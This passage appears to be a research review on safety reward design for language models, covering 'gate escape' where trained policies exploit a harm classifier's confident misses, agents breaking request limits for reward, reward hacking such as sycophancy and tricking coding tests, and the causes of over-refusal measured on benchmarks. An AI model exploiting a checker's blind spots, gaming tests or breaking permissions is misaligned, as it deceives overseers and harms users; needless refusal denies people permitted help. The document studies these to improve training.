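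Before training, the researchers compared Jev's scores with human labels. Jev gave 30 of 267 harmful answers (about 11%) a harm probability below 0.07, which they call a confident miss. It never called a harmless answer harmful with the same confidence. Of the same 30 answers, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 and WildGuard confidently missed 16. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 were independent, they would have had only about three in common.

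A policy could exploit these misses by shifting toward harmful answers that the judge is confidently wrong about, which the paper calls gate escape. The safety hacking experiments showed that best-of-N selection can amplify the same kind of error without training.

### The share and the amount of harm that passes

Confident misses can make up a growing share of harmful answers even while they become rarer. The study therefore reports two measures. The share is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful answers. The amount is the number of confident misses divided by the number of all answers to harmful prompts. It follows that

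amount = rate of harmful answers × share.

Qwen3Guard, which was not used in the reward, classified answers as harmful or not. The table compares the first 50 steps of training with steps 150–299. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability, seed 42 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| probability, seed 43 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
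| cut, seed 42 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| cut, seed 43 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently missed rose in all four runs, but that alone does not show that the policies learned to exploit Jev. In the main probability run (seed 42), harmful answers fell by 71% and confident misses by 64%. The share rose because training reduced the harm that Jev missed slightly less than the harm it detected. The paper calls this concentration.

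Under the cut reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points. Both increases were statistically significant, which the study counts as escape. Measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, the increases were about 0.6 and 0.7 points. By contrast, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including four with Qwen2.5-7B, but the fall was significant in only seven of the 11.

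These misses lie far from the cutoff, so they aren't bunching. The paper doesn't report how many answers scored just under 0.5.

Confident misses also explain only a small part of the difference in harm between the two rewards. Late in training, 12.6% and 8.7% of answers under the cut reward were harmful without being confident misses, compared with about 2.5% and 2.7% under the probability reward. Some of these answers under the cut reward may have scored between 0.07 and 0.5, which still earned full marks. Others were probably answers that Jev flagged but that the policy hadn't yet stopped giving. The cut reward therefore seems to have been less effective at training the policy to avoid harm, as well as easier to exploit.

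A developer who looked only at HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, might have missed the problem. The starting model gave harmful answers 28.7% of the time. The two runs with the cut reward ended at 16.3% and 16.7%, and the two with the probability reward ended at 4.0% and 15.3%. These results also depend heavily on when training stops. The second probability run had a rate of 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300.

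### Why the cut reward might allow more missed harm

As noted earlier, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no learning signal under the cut reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. Each step had about 13 harmful prompts, so roughly one group per step gave a signal under the cut reward, compared with three or four under the probability reward.

Early in training, the rewards in informative groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the cut reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* describes the cut reward's signals as sparse and oversized. The larger spread probably matters less than the sparsity, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

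The two rewards also differ once flagged answers become rare. Suppose Jev gives refusals a harm probability of 0, missed harms 0.05 and flagged harms 0.9. The table shows the GRPO advantages in two groups of eight answers. The mixed group has four refusals, two missed harms and two flagged harms. The other group has six refusals and two missed harms, so every answer passes.

| Group | Reward | Refusals | Missed harm | Flagged harm |
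|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | probability | +0.62 | +0.49 | −1.73 |
| mixed | cut | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| all pass | probability | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |
| all pass | cut | 0 | 0 | none |

In the mixed group, both rewards make missed harm more likely, because it earns more than the average answer. When every answer passes, missed harm earns the least under the probability reward. The difference is only 0.05, but dividing by the small standard deviation makes the update push strongly against missed harm. Under the cut reward, all eight answers earn 1, so the update doesn't favour refusals over missed harm.

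This example would explain why the amount fell under one reward and rose under the other, but the study didn't test that explanation. The example also assumes that the judge scores missed harm as at least slightly riskier than a refusal. If both get the same score, a graded reward has the same weakness as one with a cutoff.

Something like this may have happened when the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept the probability reward. As measured by gpt-oss, confidently passed harm rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, but not in the other, where it went from 1.18% to 1.54%. Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal but then complied. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, and its labels showed no clear change in confidently passed harm. A graded reward therefore doesn't rule out escape, and detecting it can depend on which classifier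 counts the harm.

It is also unclear how far the result from cutting Jev's score at 0.5 generalises. That reward was never tried on Qwen. In another condition, where GPT-4o mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on every answer to a harmful prompt, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

Even on Llama, part of the rise came from a narrow set of topics. Under the cut reward, the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on health prompts (medical and mental health), and by a non-significant 1.1 and 1.2 points on the other harmful prompts. These figures imply that health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts, contributed a little over a third of the total rise. This result depends on Qwen3Guard's ratings, because gpt-oss's ratings showed no significant change on the same prompts.

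### Refusals under the two rewards

The cut reward didn't increase over-refusal, which the study measures with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that the model refused after training with each of the two seeds.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 28.7 | 17.9 |
| Jev's probability | 25.6 / 15.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
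| Jev's probability, cut at 0.5 | 9.0 / 24.0 | not tested |
| Jev's probability, with uncertain answers sent to GPT-4o mini | 49.7 / 39.3 | 74.3 / 17.7 |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict on every answer | 29.7 / 31.5 | 19.2 / 15.5 |

On Llama, refusals fell below the starting model's level in both runs with the cutoff reward. This is only a weak test of the refusal rule, because the reward on borderline and general prompts directly penalised refusing. But it shows that a jump in the reward on harmful prompts doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless ones.

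Refusals rose on Llama when GPT-4o mini judged the answers that Jev was unsure about (those with a harm probability between 0.07 and 0.93). In a human-labelled sample, GPT-4o mini flagged 18 of the 31 harmless answers in this range, or 58.1%. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%.

False alarms at that rate would make refusing much more attractive. Suppose a harmless answer has p = 0.3 and a refusal earns 1. Under the probability reward, the answer earns 0.7, so the refusal earns 0.3 more. If GPT-4o mini flags such answers 58% of the time, they earn 0.42 on average, so the refusal earns 0.58 more. Under the cut reward, the answer and the refusal both pass and earn 1. GPT-4o mini's false alarms may therefore have caused more refusals than the jump at Jev's cutoff did.

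But false alarms can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-4o mini judged every answer, including the uncertain ones, Llama's refusal rate stayed close to the starting model's. On Qwen, using Jev's probability without a second judge raised refusals from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%.

The graded reward favors the lowest risk score, which might explain the Qwen result. As on Llama 2's tagged prompts, a refusal earns more than a harmless answer whenever its harm probability is lower, even if both are clearly safe. A yes-or-no verdict removes this incentive, and refusals stayed near their starting level in the Qwen runs that used GPT-4o mini's verdict. But the same incentive should have increased refusals on Llama, where they fell.

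Chance may explain some of these contradictions. The two Qwen runs that sent uncertain answers to GPT-4o mini differed by 57 points, though only the random seed had changed. Two seeds per condition are too few to separate the effects of the jump, the false alarms and the graded score.

### How much of the missed harm was real?

The researchers also asked two people to label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two probability-reward runs, which used a stronger KL penalty than the main runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 answers that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these. Qwen3Guard had labeled 18 of the 60 "unsafe", the label used to compute the share and the amount, but people considered only two of those 18 harmful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* concludes that the automatic counts overstate confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

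The two reviewers often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 on the whole sample (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They never both labeled a confident miss "harmful". Counting an answer as harmful if either reviewer did raises the 13.3% to 33.3%. People therefore seem to disagree about whether many of these answers are harmful.

If Qwen3Guard also overstated harm ninefold under the cut reward, the share of harmful answers in the first run would have risen from about 0.3% to 0.4%, which is still an increase but a small one. The audit didn't cover any cut-reward runs, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

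Using a stronger judge wouldn't have solved the problem. Ten confidently passed answers in the sample were harmful according to the human labels. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. Making Jev's confidence requirement stricter would help. In tests before training, raising it from 93% to 99% reduced confident misses from 11.2% of harmful answers to 1.9%, but 63% of all answers would then have needed a second judge.

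### A hard gate in mathematics training

In mathematics, a yes-or-no gate seems to prevent exploitation. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 competition problems whose last part is typically a proof. A judge model, o3-mini, compared each solution with one written by a person. It gave a verdict on correctness and a score q, from 1 to 5, for the quality of the reasoning. The reward with a hard gate was

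0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, q/4) if the solution was correct, and 0 otherwise.

A correct solution earned between 0.7 and 1, depending on the quality of its reasoning. The researchers also tried a soft gate, which let wrong solutions earn some reward, and a linear combination of correctness and reasoning quality with no gate.

| Gate | Correct on test problems | Wrong solutions with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
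|---|---|---|
| hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| none | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The last column, which Tu and colleagues call the reward-hacking rate, measures how often a wrong solution got a high score for its reasoning. It doesn't show that the policy learned to write convincing but wrong proofs. The 0% may also follow partly from how the rate is defined, because a hard gate gives wrong solutions no credit for their reasoning. Accuracy is a better test, but there were only 46 test problems, so the hard gate's lead is about two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate.

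Still, the experiment suggests why a hard gate can help. Without one, a fluent but invalid proof can earn reward for its style. The gate withholds that reward unless the proof is correct, which is easier to judge reliably when a reference solution is available. In a blind check of 20 randomly chosen solutions, people agreed with the correctness verdict on 19.

A safety gate can protect the helpfulness score in the same way, but it can't protect against harm that its classifier misses. In the Jev experiment, the policy exploited the pass/fail check, whereas the mathematics gate mainly guarded against errors in the reasoning score.

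The mathematics reward also stays graded among correct solutions, whereas Jev's cut reward is the same for every passing answer.

### A penalty for breaking permissions

An exact check allows a cleaner test of a yes-or-no safety signal. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which an agent could earn more reward by breaking a stated rule. For example, an agent might be authorised to make only a limited number of requests to an outside service, but the software would let it exceed the limit and finish more work. Every task had a permitted way to reach its basic goal.

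Because the software recorded each action, it could determine whether the agent had ever broken the rule. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on either the task reward alone or

task reward − λ × v,

where v is 1 if the record contains any violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. This is a flat deduction and not a full gate, since an agent that breaks a rule still earns more by doing more work. The best permitted strategy earns more than the best violating one only if λ is larger than the difference in their task rewards. If they earn 0.7 and 1.0 before the deduction, λ must be above 0.3.

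The table gives results for tasks with a request limit. Each figure comes from 48 attempts, and the amount of work runs from 0 to 1.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

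Trained on the task reward alone, the agent did more work, but largely by breaking the limit. With the penalty added, it complied more often than the starting model and also did more useful work. The gain in work was tiny under the strict limit but much larger when the agent was allowed to make more requests, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the outside service.

The refusal rule helps explain this result. The check never penalises an agent that follows the rules, so the chance of a false alarm is zero, and permitted work earns more than declining whenever the work itself is worth more. A safety classifier can penalise permitted work by mistake, so declining may earn more even when the work is worth more.

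The penalty also reduced but did not eliminate violations in agents that had already learned to break the rules. Its effect extended to some new kinds of task. On 32 tasks where the requirements for evidence and approval changed during the work, agents trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on the task reward alone. Each comparison used one trained policy per condition, so the results don't show how much outcomes would vary between training runs. The check also covers only the rules that Shen wrote into the software, and a log rarely shows whether a written answer helps someone cause harm.

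### Does the gate's reliability decide?

These results suggest that hard gates work when the check is reliable and are easier to exploit when it isn't. The permission check was exact, the mathematics judge had a reference solution, and the safety judge missed about a tenth of harmful answers. But the experiments also used different models, tasks and rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reliability. A better test keeps the form of the gate the same and varies the check's reliability.

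In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, the auditor, to read a reward model's internal activations and estimate the probability A that an answer is good and doesn't exploit the reward model. When training the language model, they multiplied the ordinary reward by A^γ, where γ sets how severely a low A reduces the reward. They tested this on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, which puts agreement before accuracy, needlessly long answers, and code that exploits the tests.

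The researchers also tried different ways of choosing the auditor's training examples, which produced auditors of different quality. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC is an average over the three kinds of hacking, and the last two columns give hacking rates in percent.

| Auditor's AUROC | Sycophancy | Tricking coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| no auditor | 67.6 | 56.9 |
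| 0.58 | 49.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.70 | 41.0 | 25.8 |
| 0.74 | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| 0.82 | 36.4 | 18.4 |

Better auditors generally led to less hacking, and a separate comparison on coding found the same. The auditor trained on coding had an AUROC of 0.84 on that task and reduced how often the model tricked tests from 61.3% to 19.6%. An auditor trained on overlong answers had an AUROC of only 0.55 on coding and reduced the rate to 51.6%.

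The auditor's reliability limits how severe the gate can be. In one test, the auditor's average score A was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, an answer with the genuine average keeps 79% of its reward and one with the exploit average keeps 4%. At γ = 10, the genuine answer would keep only 31%, while the exploit's share would fall only from 4% to nearly zero. As γ grows further, the gate approaches a hard cutoff that rewards only answers the auditor scores with complete certainty (A = 1).

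Beigi and colleagues found the best balance at γ = 2 for sycophancy and answer length, and at γ = 3 for coding. At higher values, hacking continued to fall, but the gate suppressed too many genuine answers. At the best settings, genuine answers kept 79–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%, even though the auditor misclassified about 4–9% of each kind. The study didn't measure safety refusals, so it doesn't show whether a more severe gate would increase them.

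Work by Wang (2026) provides some further support for the role of reliability. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that how much policies trained with GRPO exploited a judge of answer correctness varied with the judge's accuracy.

But reliability can't explain the main result of the Jev experiment, since the cut reward and the probability reward used the same judge. The form of the reward made a difference in that experiment, at least on one model. A judge's accuracy before training doesn't predict the outcome either. Jev and WildGuard had nearly identical F1 scores on human-labelled answers, 0.768 and 0.763, and similar rates of confident misses. Yet with the same graded reward, only WildGuard showed a sign of escape.

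The pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. The analysis of random and systematic errors showed that a policy can exploit a mistake only if it can learn which answers trigger it. Errors are unlikely to follow a learnable pattern when the grader checks a log of an agent's actions, and a reference solution limits which wrong proofs a grader accepts. But a safety classifier has only the prompt and the answer to judge from, and the policy controls the answer's wording.

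An experiment could test this by damaging an exact check such as Shen's in two ways. In one version, the check would miss a random 10% of violations. In the other, it would miss the same share, but all of one type. If the pattern of misses matters, agents should learn to commit the missed violations far more often in the second version. Running both versions with a yes-or-no penalty and with a graded one would also show whether grading still helps when the check gives an exploitable violation the same score as permitted work.

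## How much of the over-refusal seen in benchmarks comes from gates?

Published benchmarks don't show how much over-refusal comes from gates, because they measure how often models refuse harmless requests without identifying the cause. A gate in the training reward is only one possible cause. On some commercial services, a separate filter blocks many requests, whatever the model has learned. Fine-tuning on example refusals has also produced heavy over-refusal in experiments that used no reward. To measure a gate's share, researchers would have to train the same model twice and change only the shape of the reward.

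### How benchmarks measure over-refusal

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was the first benchmark built to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, written by hand in ten categories, that resemble unsafe ones. Many contain an alarming word with an innocent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. For contrast, another 200 prompts use similar wording to ask for something harmful, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Graders sort the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

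OR-Bench (2024) is larger, with 80,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in ten categories, all generated by language models, and a separate set of toxic prompts as a check. Most researchers report results on OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of prompts that were selected because they were difficult for strong models. A 20% refusal rate on this subset therefore doesn't mean that a model refuses 20% of ordinary harmless requests. Because the prompts were generated automatically, some of the "harmless" ones may deserve a refusal.

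Public benchmark prompts can end up in training data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and also listed XSTest among their tests. A good XSTest score would partly reflect training on the same prompts.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the scoring method. Many studies search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this method with two judge models, counting a refusal only when both judges agreed. On 7,664 benchmark prompts, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching undercounted refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%.

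The table shows the judges' results from August 2026 as percentages of the prompts in each set. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones. The figures cover only refusals that the model wrote itself.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
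| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest barely separates these models any more, since 0.4% is one prompt and 2.8% is seven. OR-Bench-Hard still separates them, and it ranks them in almost the same order as HarmBench. OR-Bench also found that models which refused more toxic prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones. A gate could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that makes a model more likely to refuse.

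Refusals are much rarer in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tests three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of these prompts may have been harmful, so the over-refusal rates are probably lower. Beam was more reluctant than other models to answer harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but the report finds no sign that this reluctance extends to everyday requests.

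### Refusals of biological research

In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models for over-refusal on protein-design tasks. Their benchmark, *RefusalBench* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name presented at the EACL 2026 conference), has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same but the target protein changes. For example, the benign version might ask for a molecule that binds to a human protein, the borderline version for one that binds to a tuberculosis protein, and the dual-use version for one that binds to a bacterial toxin.

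Each model answered every prompt five times, and three judge models from other companies classified the answers. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-trained model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates in percent for seven of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
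| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Refusal rates over all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A model can evidently refuse openly harmful prompts without refusing most benign ones, since Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful prompt but only 3.0% of the benign ones. Kimi K2.6 also refused every openly harmful prompt, but it refused 91.5% of the benign ones.

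The other columns are harder to judge. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse them. The paper's definition of a refusal also varies. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results but 11.9% in the supplement, apparently because the second figure includes off-topic and empty replies.

Applied Scientific Intelligence has since added newer models to the online results table for its benchmark, *RefusalBench*. The table lists a refusal rate of 57% on benign prompts for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 77% for Opus 4.7, but two of the three judges had changed in between.

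*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found more selective refusals in a test of biology knowledge. Overly cautious models mostly refused permissible questions that bordered on dangerous knowledge, and seldom refused questions about plainly harmless biology.

### A filter on the service or a habit of the model?

A company can use a classifier to block requests before the model answers, and to check answers afterwards. Users see a blocked request or answer as a refusal, but the classifier's decision doesn't depend on what the model learned from its reward, so removing a gate from training would leave these refusals in place.

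RefusalBench's results for Anthropic's service show how easily filtered replies can be confused with a model's own refusals. The four Claude models produced 2,223 refusals, and 2,218 of them (99.8%) carried the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models use a few standard refusal templates rather than reasoning case by case. But the benchmark automatically assigns this code to filtered replies, without consulting the judges. The 99.8% may therefore reflect how the benchmark records blocked requests more than what the refusals said.

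Other results are stronger evidence of a filter. In a follow-up test, the overwhelming majority of refusals from the two Claude models tested were marked as filtered content. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same outcome in 697 of 703 matched trials. A shared filter would explain this agreement, since two separately trained models that sample their answers at random would be unlikely to agree so closely on borderline cases.

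The follow-up also tested 36 of the prompts with four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. One of these told the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 86.7% depending on the instruction, while Opus 4.7's stayed between 94.4% and 100%. Opus 4.7 kept refusing even under the permissive instructions, so its narrow range is not only due to having little room to refuse more.

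Refusals depended on the kind of task as well as the target, so this filter seems to be more than a simple list of dangerous organisms. On benign prompts about human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and every request to make a protein more stable.

Jordan separated the two sources of refusal more directly, by reading the status codes that each provider's service returned. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to another 6.2%. The filter accounted for almost three quarters of the 23.6% total. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the six models for written refusals alone, but the third highest with blocked requests included.

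Even these codes don't fully show what the policy learned, because nobody knows which of the blocked prompts Opus 5 would have refused. Its own refusal rate on the whole set is between 6.2%, if it would have answered all the blocked prompts, and 23.6%, if it would have refused them all.

The share of over-refusals that comes from gates differs between models, even within one company. An input filter blocked none of the requests to Haiku 4.5, so nearly all of its 32.8% over-refusal rate came from the model. LatchBio, a biology software company, attributes Grok 4.6's refusals on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmark mainly to xAI's model itself, unlike those of other models it had tested. Training may explain refusals that a model writes itself, but the over-refusal rate doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

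### False refusals in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues published Llama 2's gate and measured false refusals as they varied the amount of safety data. They trained six versions of the model, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. They then used a classifier to find refusals that cited irrelevant safety concerns.

On ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals became more common as safety data increased, but stayed at around 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts that Meta designed to look adversarial, the rate rose from roughly 15% to roughly 27%, or about 25 more refusals. The gap between the two sets is far larger than the effect of the extra data. The low rate on ordinary prompts fits the results from WildChat, where refusals were also rare.

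These figures don't establish how much the gate contributed to over-refusal. Touvron and colleagues changed the amount of safety data but not the shape of the reward, and they report no version trained with an ungated reward for comparison. They also describe making the six versions by supervised fine-tuning from the pretrained model, so the gated reward may have played no part. More safety data could have increased false refusals through any of the mechanisms researchers have since proposed.

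### Alarming words

The simplest rival explanation is that models learn to associate certain words with refusal. A model that has seen "bomb" or "kill" mostly in harmful requests may refuse any request that contains them. Touvron and colleagues found such words in many of Llama 2's false refusals, including its refusal of a request for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. XSTest's safe prompts test for this error, and the low refusal rates in 2026 suggest that leading models now make it much less often.

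In the refusals that remain, the models were apparently reacting to what the user wanted to obtain, and words alone can't explain them. Jordan took 265 harmless or controversial requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, which a model had refused on some attempts and answered on others, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time with 263 of the 265. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 29. The rewrites also changed some of the wording, but the topic was the same.

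### Similarity inside the model

Lu and colleagues, writing in March 2026, trace over-refusal to how a model represents prompts. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, because they share the same weights. To first order, a training step on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt x′ by

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

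Here η is the step size, G is the error signal from the training example, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how strongly the two prompts are linked. It is the product of the gradients of the model's scores on each prompt, so it is large when the same weights influence the scores on both. If K is large for a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one, teaching the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second. Lu and colleagues apply the formula to the first token of the reply.

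In one study, researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20%. The link between harmful prompts and these lookalikes stayed strong throughout training. For one ordinary question about hurricanes, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

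The measurements of K used only 25 prompts of each type, and a correlation between K and refusal wouldn't prove causation. Lu and colleagues therefore also trained models to separate harmful prompts from lookalikes before the safety training. They report that this reduced over-refusal, although the overlap with XSTest weakens that evidence.

This training used supervised examples with no reward or gate, so over-refusal above 20% can arise without either. The explanation also fits Che and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which training on hard questions made a model decline easy ones.

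### Harmless cues in the safety data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the harmless details in harmful training examples. For example, a request to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents mentions an office, a filing cabinet and documents. If the model sees these details only alongside refusals, it may learn to refuse harmless requests that mention them. The paper calls such details refusal triggers.

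To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. The cabinet example became a question about getting documents from a cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on the harmful examples alone, it refused all the cleaned requests. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4% of the cleaned requests, but only 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped more of the original details.

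Xue and colleagues then trained the same Llama model with two sets of harmless examples. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and the other was built from the cleaned requests. They did this with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, where a rule checked whether responses were harmful. The table shows percentages. JBench-B contains 100 harmless requests that mirror harmful ones, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the last column shows how often harmful requests got a response without a refusal phrase.

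| Training | Harmless examples | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | JBench-B refusals | GSM8K refusals | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 16.8 | 10 | 0 | 84.6 |
| supervised | Alpaca | 99.9 | 96 | 95.8 | 0 |
| supervised | matched | 59.2 | 56 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| reinforcement | Alpaca | 98.5 | 67 | 0 | 0.3 |
| reinforcement | matched | 57.1 | 18 | 0 | 9.7 |

The two reinforcement learning runs used the same reward rule. Changing the harmless examples cut refusals by 41 points on OR-Bench-Hard and 49 points on JBench-B, so the choice of data alone can have a large effect.

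However, the model trained with matched examples also refused fewer harmful requests, and its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard were still more than three times as common as before safety training. At least in the supervised runs, the two sets also differed in size, with 248 matched examples and about 22,000 from Alpaca. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, which can overcount or undercount them.

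The results for models trained on Alpaca also show that refusals can spread further without a reward than with one. After supervised training, the model refused almost every mathematics problem. After reinforcement learning, it refused none of them, though it still refused nearly all of OR-Bench-Hard. These results compare whole training methods, so they don't show that rewards limit over-refusal in general.

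### Why correct examples may not be enough

Developers often add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers, yet some over-refusal remains. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) tries to explain why by examining the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and the gradients that update its weights.

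In plots of the representations, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. This overlap is suggestive at best, because a plot compresses thousands of dimensions into a few, and groups that overlap in it may still be separate in the full space.

The gradient argument is more specific. For a harmless prompt, write g_help for the gradient of the training loss when the target is a helpful answer, and g_refuse for the gradient when the target is a refusal. Write g_harm for the average gradient from harmful training examples. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the logarithm of the ratio between the refusal's probability and the helpful answer's by about

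η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. Refusing the harmless prompt becomes more likely relative to helping if g_harm points more in the direction of g_refuse than of g_help. Chen and colleagues found that it did. They also found that gradients from different harmful examples resembled one another and concentrated in a few directions, so their effects added up. Gradients from harmless lookalikes were more scattered, which may be why adding correct examples doesn't fully cancel the push towards refusal.

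Chen and colleagues developed a training method that removes those few directions from the updates for harmless lookalikes and also separates the two groups' representations. They report up to a 14% relative improvement in over-refusal compared with the next best method. Because the method makes both changes at once, its success alone doesn't confirm the gradient argument.

These explanations based on similarity, cues and gradients mostly describe the same process at different levels. Refusals learned on harmful prompts spread to harmless prompts that resemble them. This can happen whether the reward is gated or a weighted sum, because any reward that makes refusals of harmful prompts more likely pushes the weights in a similar direction.

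### Telling a gate's effect from spreading refusals

A gate can add the incentive to refuse that the refusal rule describes. If that incentive causes the over-refusal, refusals should depend on the classifier's false alarms and on the penalty for a flagged answer. If the model is instead overgeneralizing from harmful prompts, refusals should depend on how closely a harmless prompt resembles the harmful training data.

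Existing benchmarks can't separate these predictions, because classifiers probably raise more false alarms on prompts that look harmful. A better benchmark would pair harmless prompts that resemble the harmful training data equally closely but differ in how often the classifier flags helpful answers to them. If the model refused the prompts with more false alarms more often, that would suggest the reward contributes to over-refusal. Building such a benchmark requires access to the classifier used in training. Outsiders could therefore build one for Qwen3Guard, which its developers have released, but not for the private classifiers used to train most commercial models.

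Even that result would be indirect evidence. To attribute over-refusal to a gate, a developer would have to train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts, safety classifier, helpfulness model and number of steps. One would receive a gated reward and the other a smooth combination of the safety and helpfulness scores. The Jev experiment comes closest, but it tested a cutoff without a helpfulness branch.

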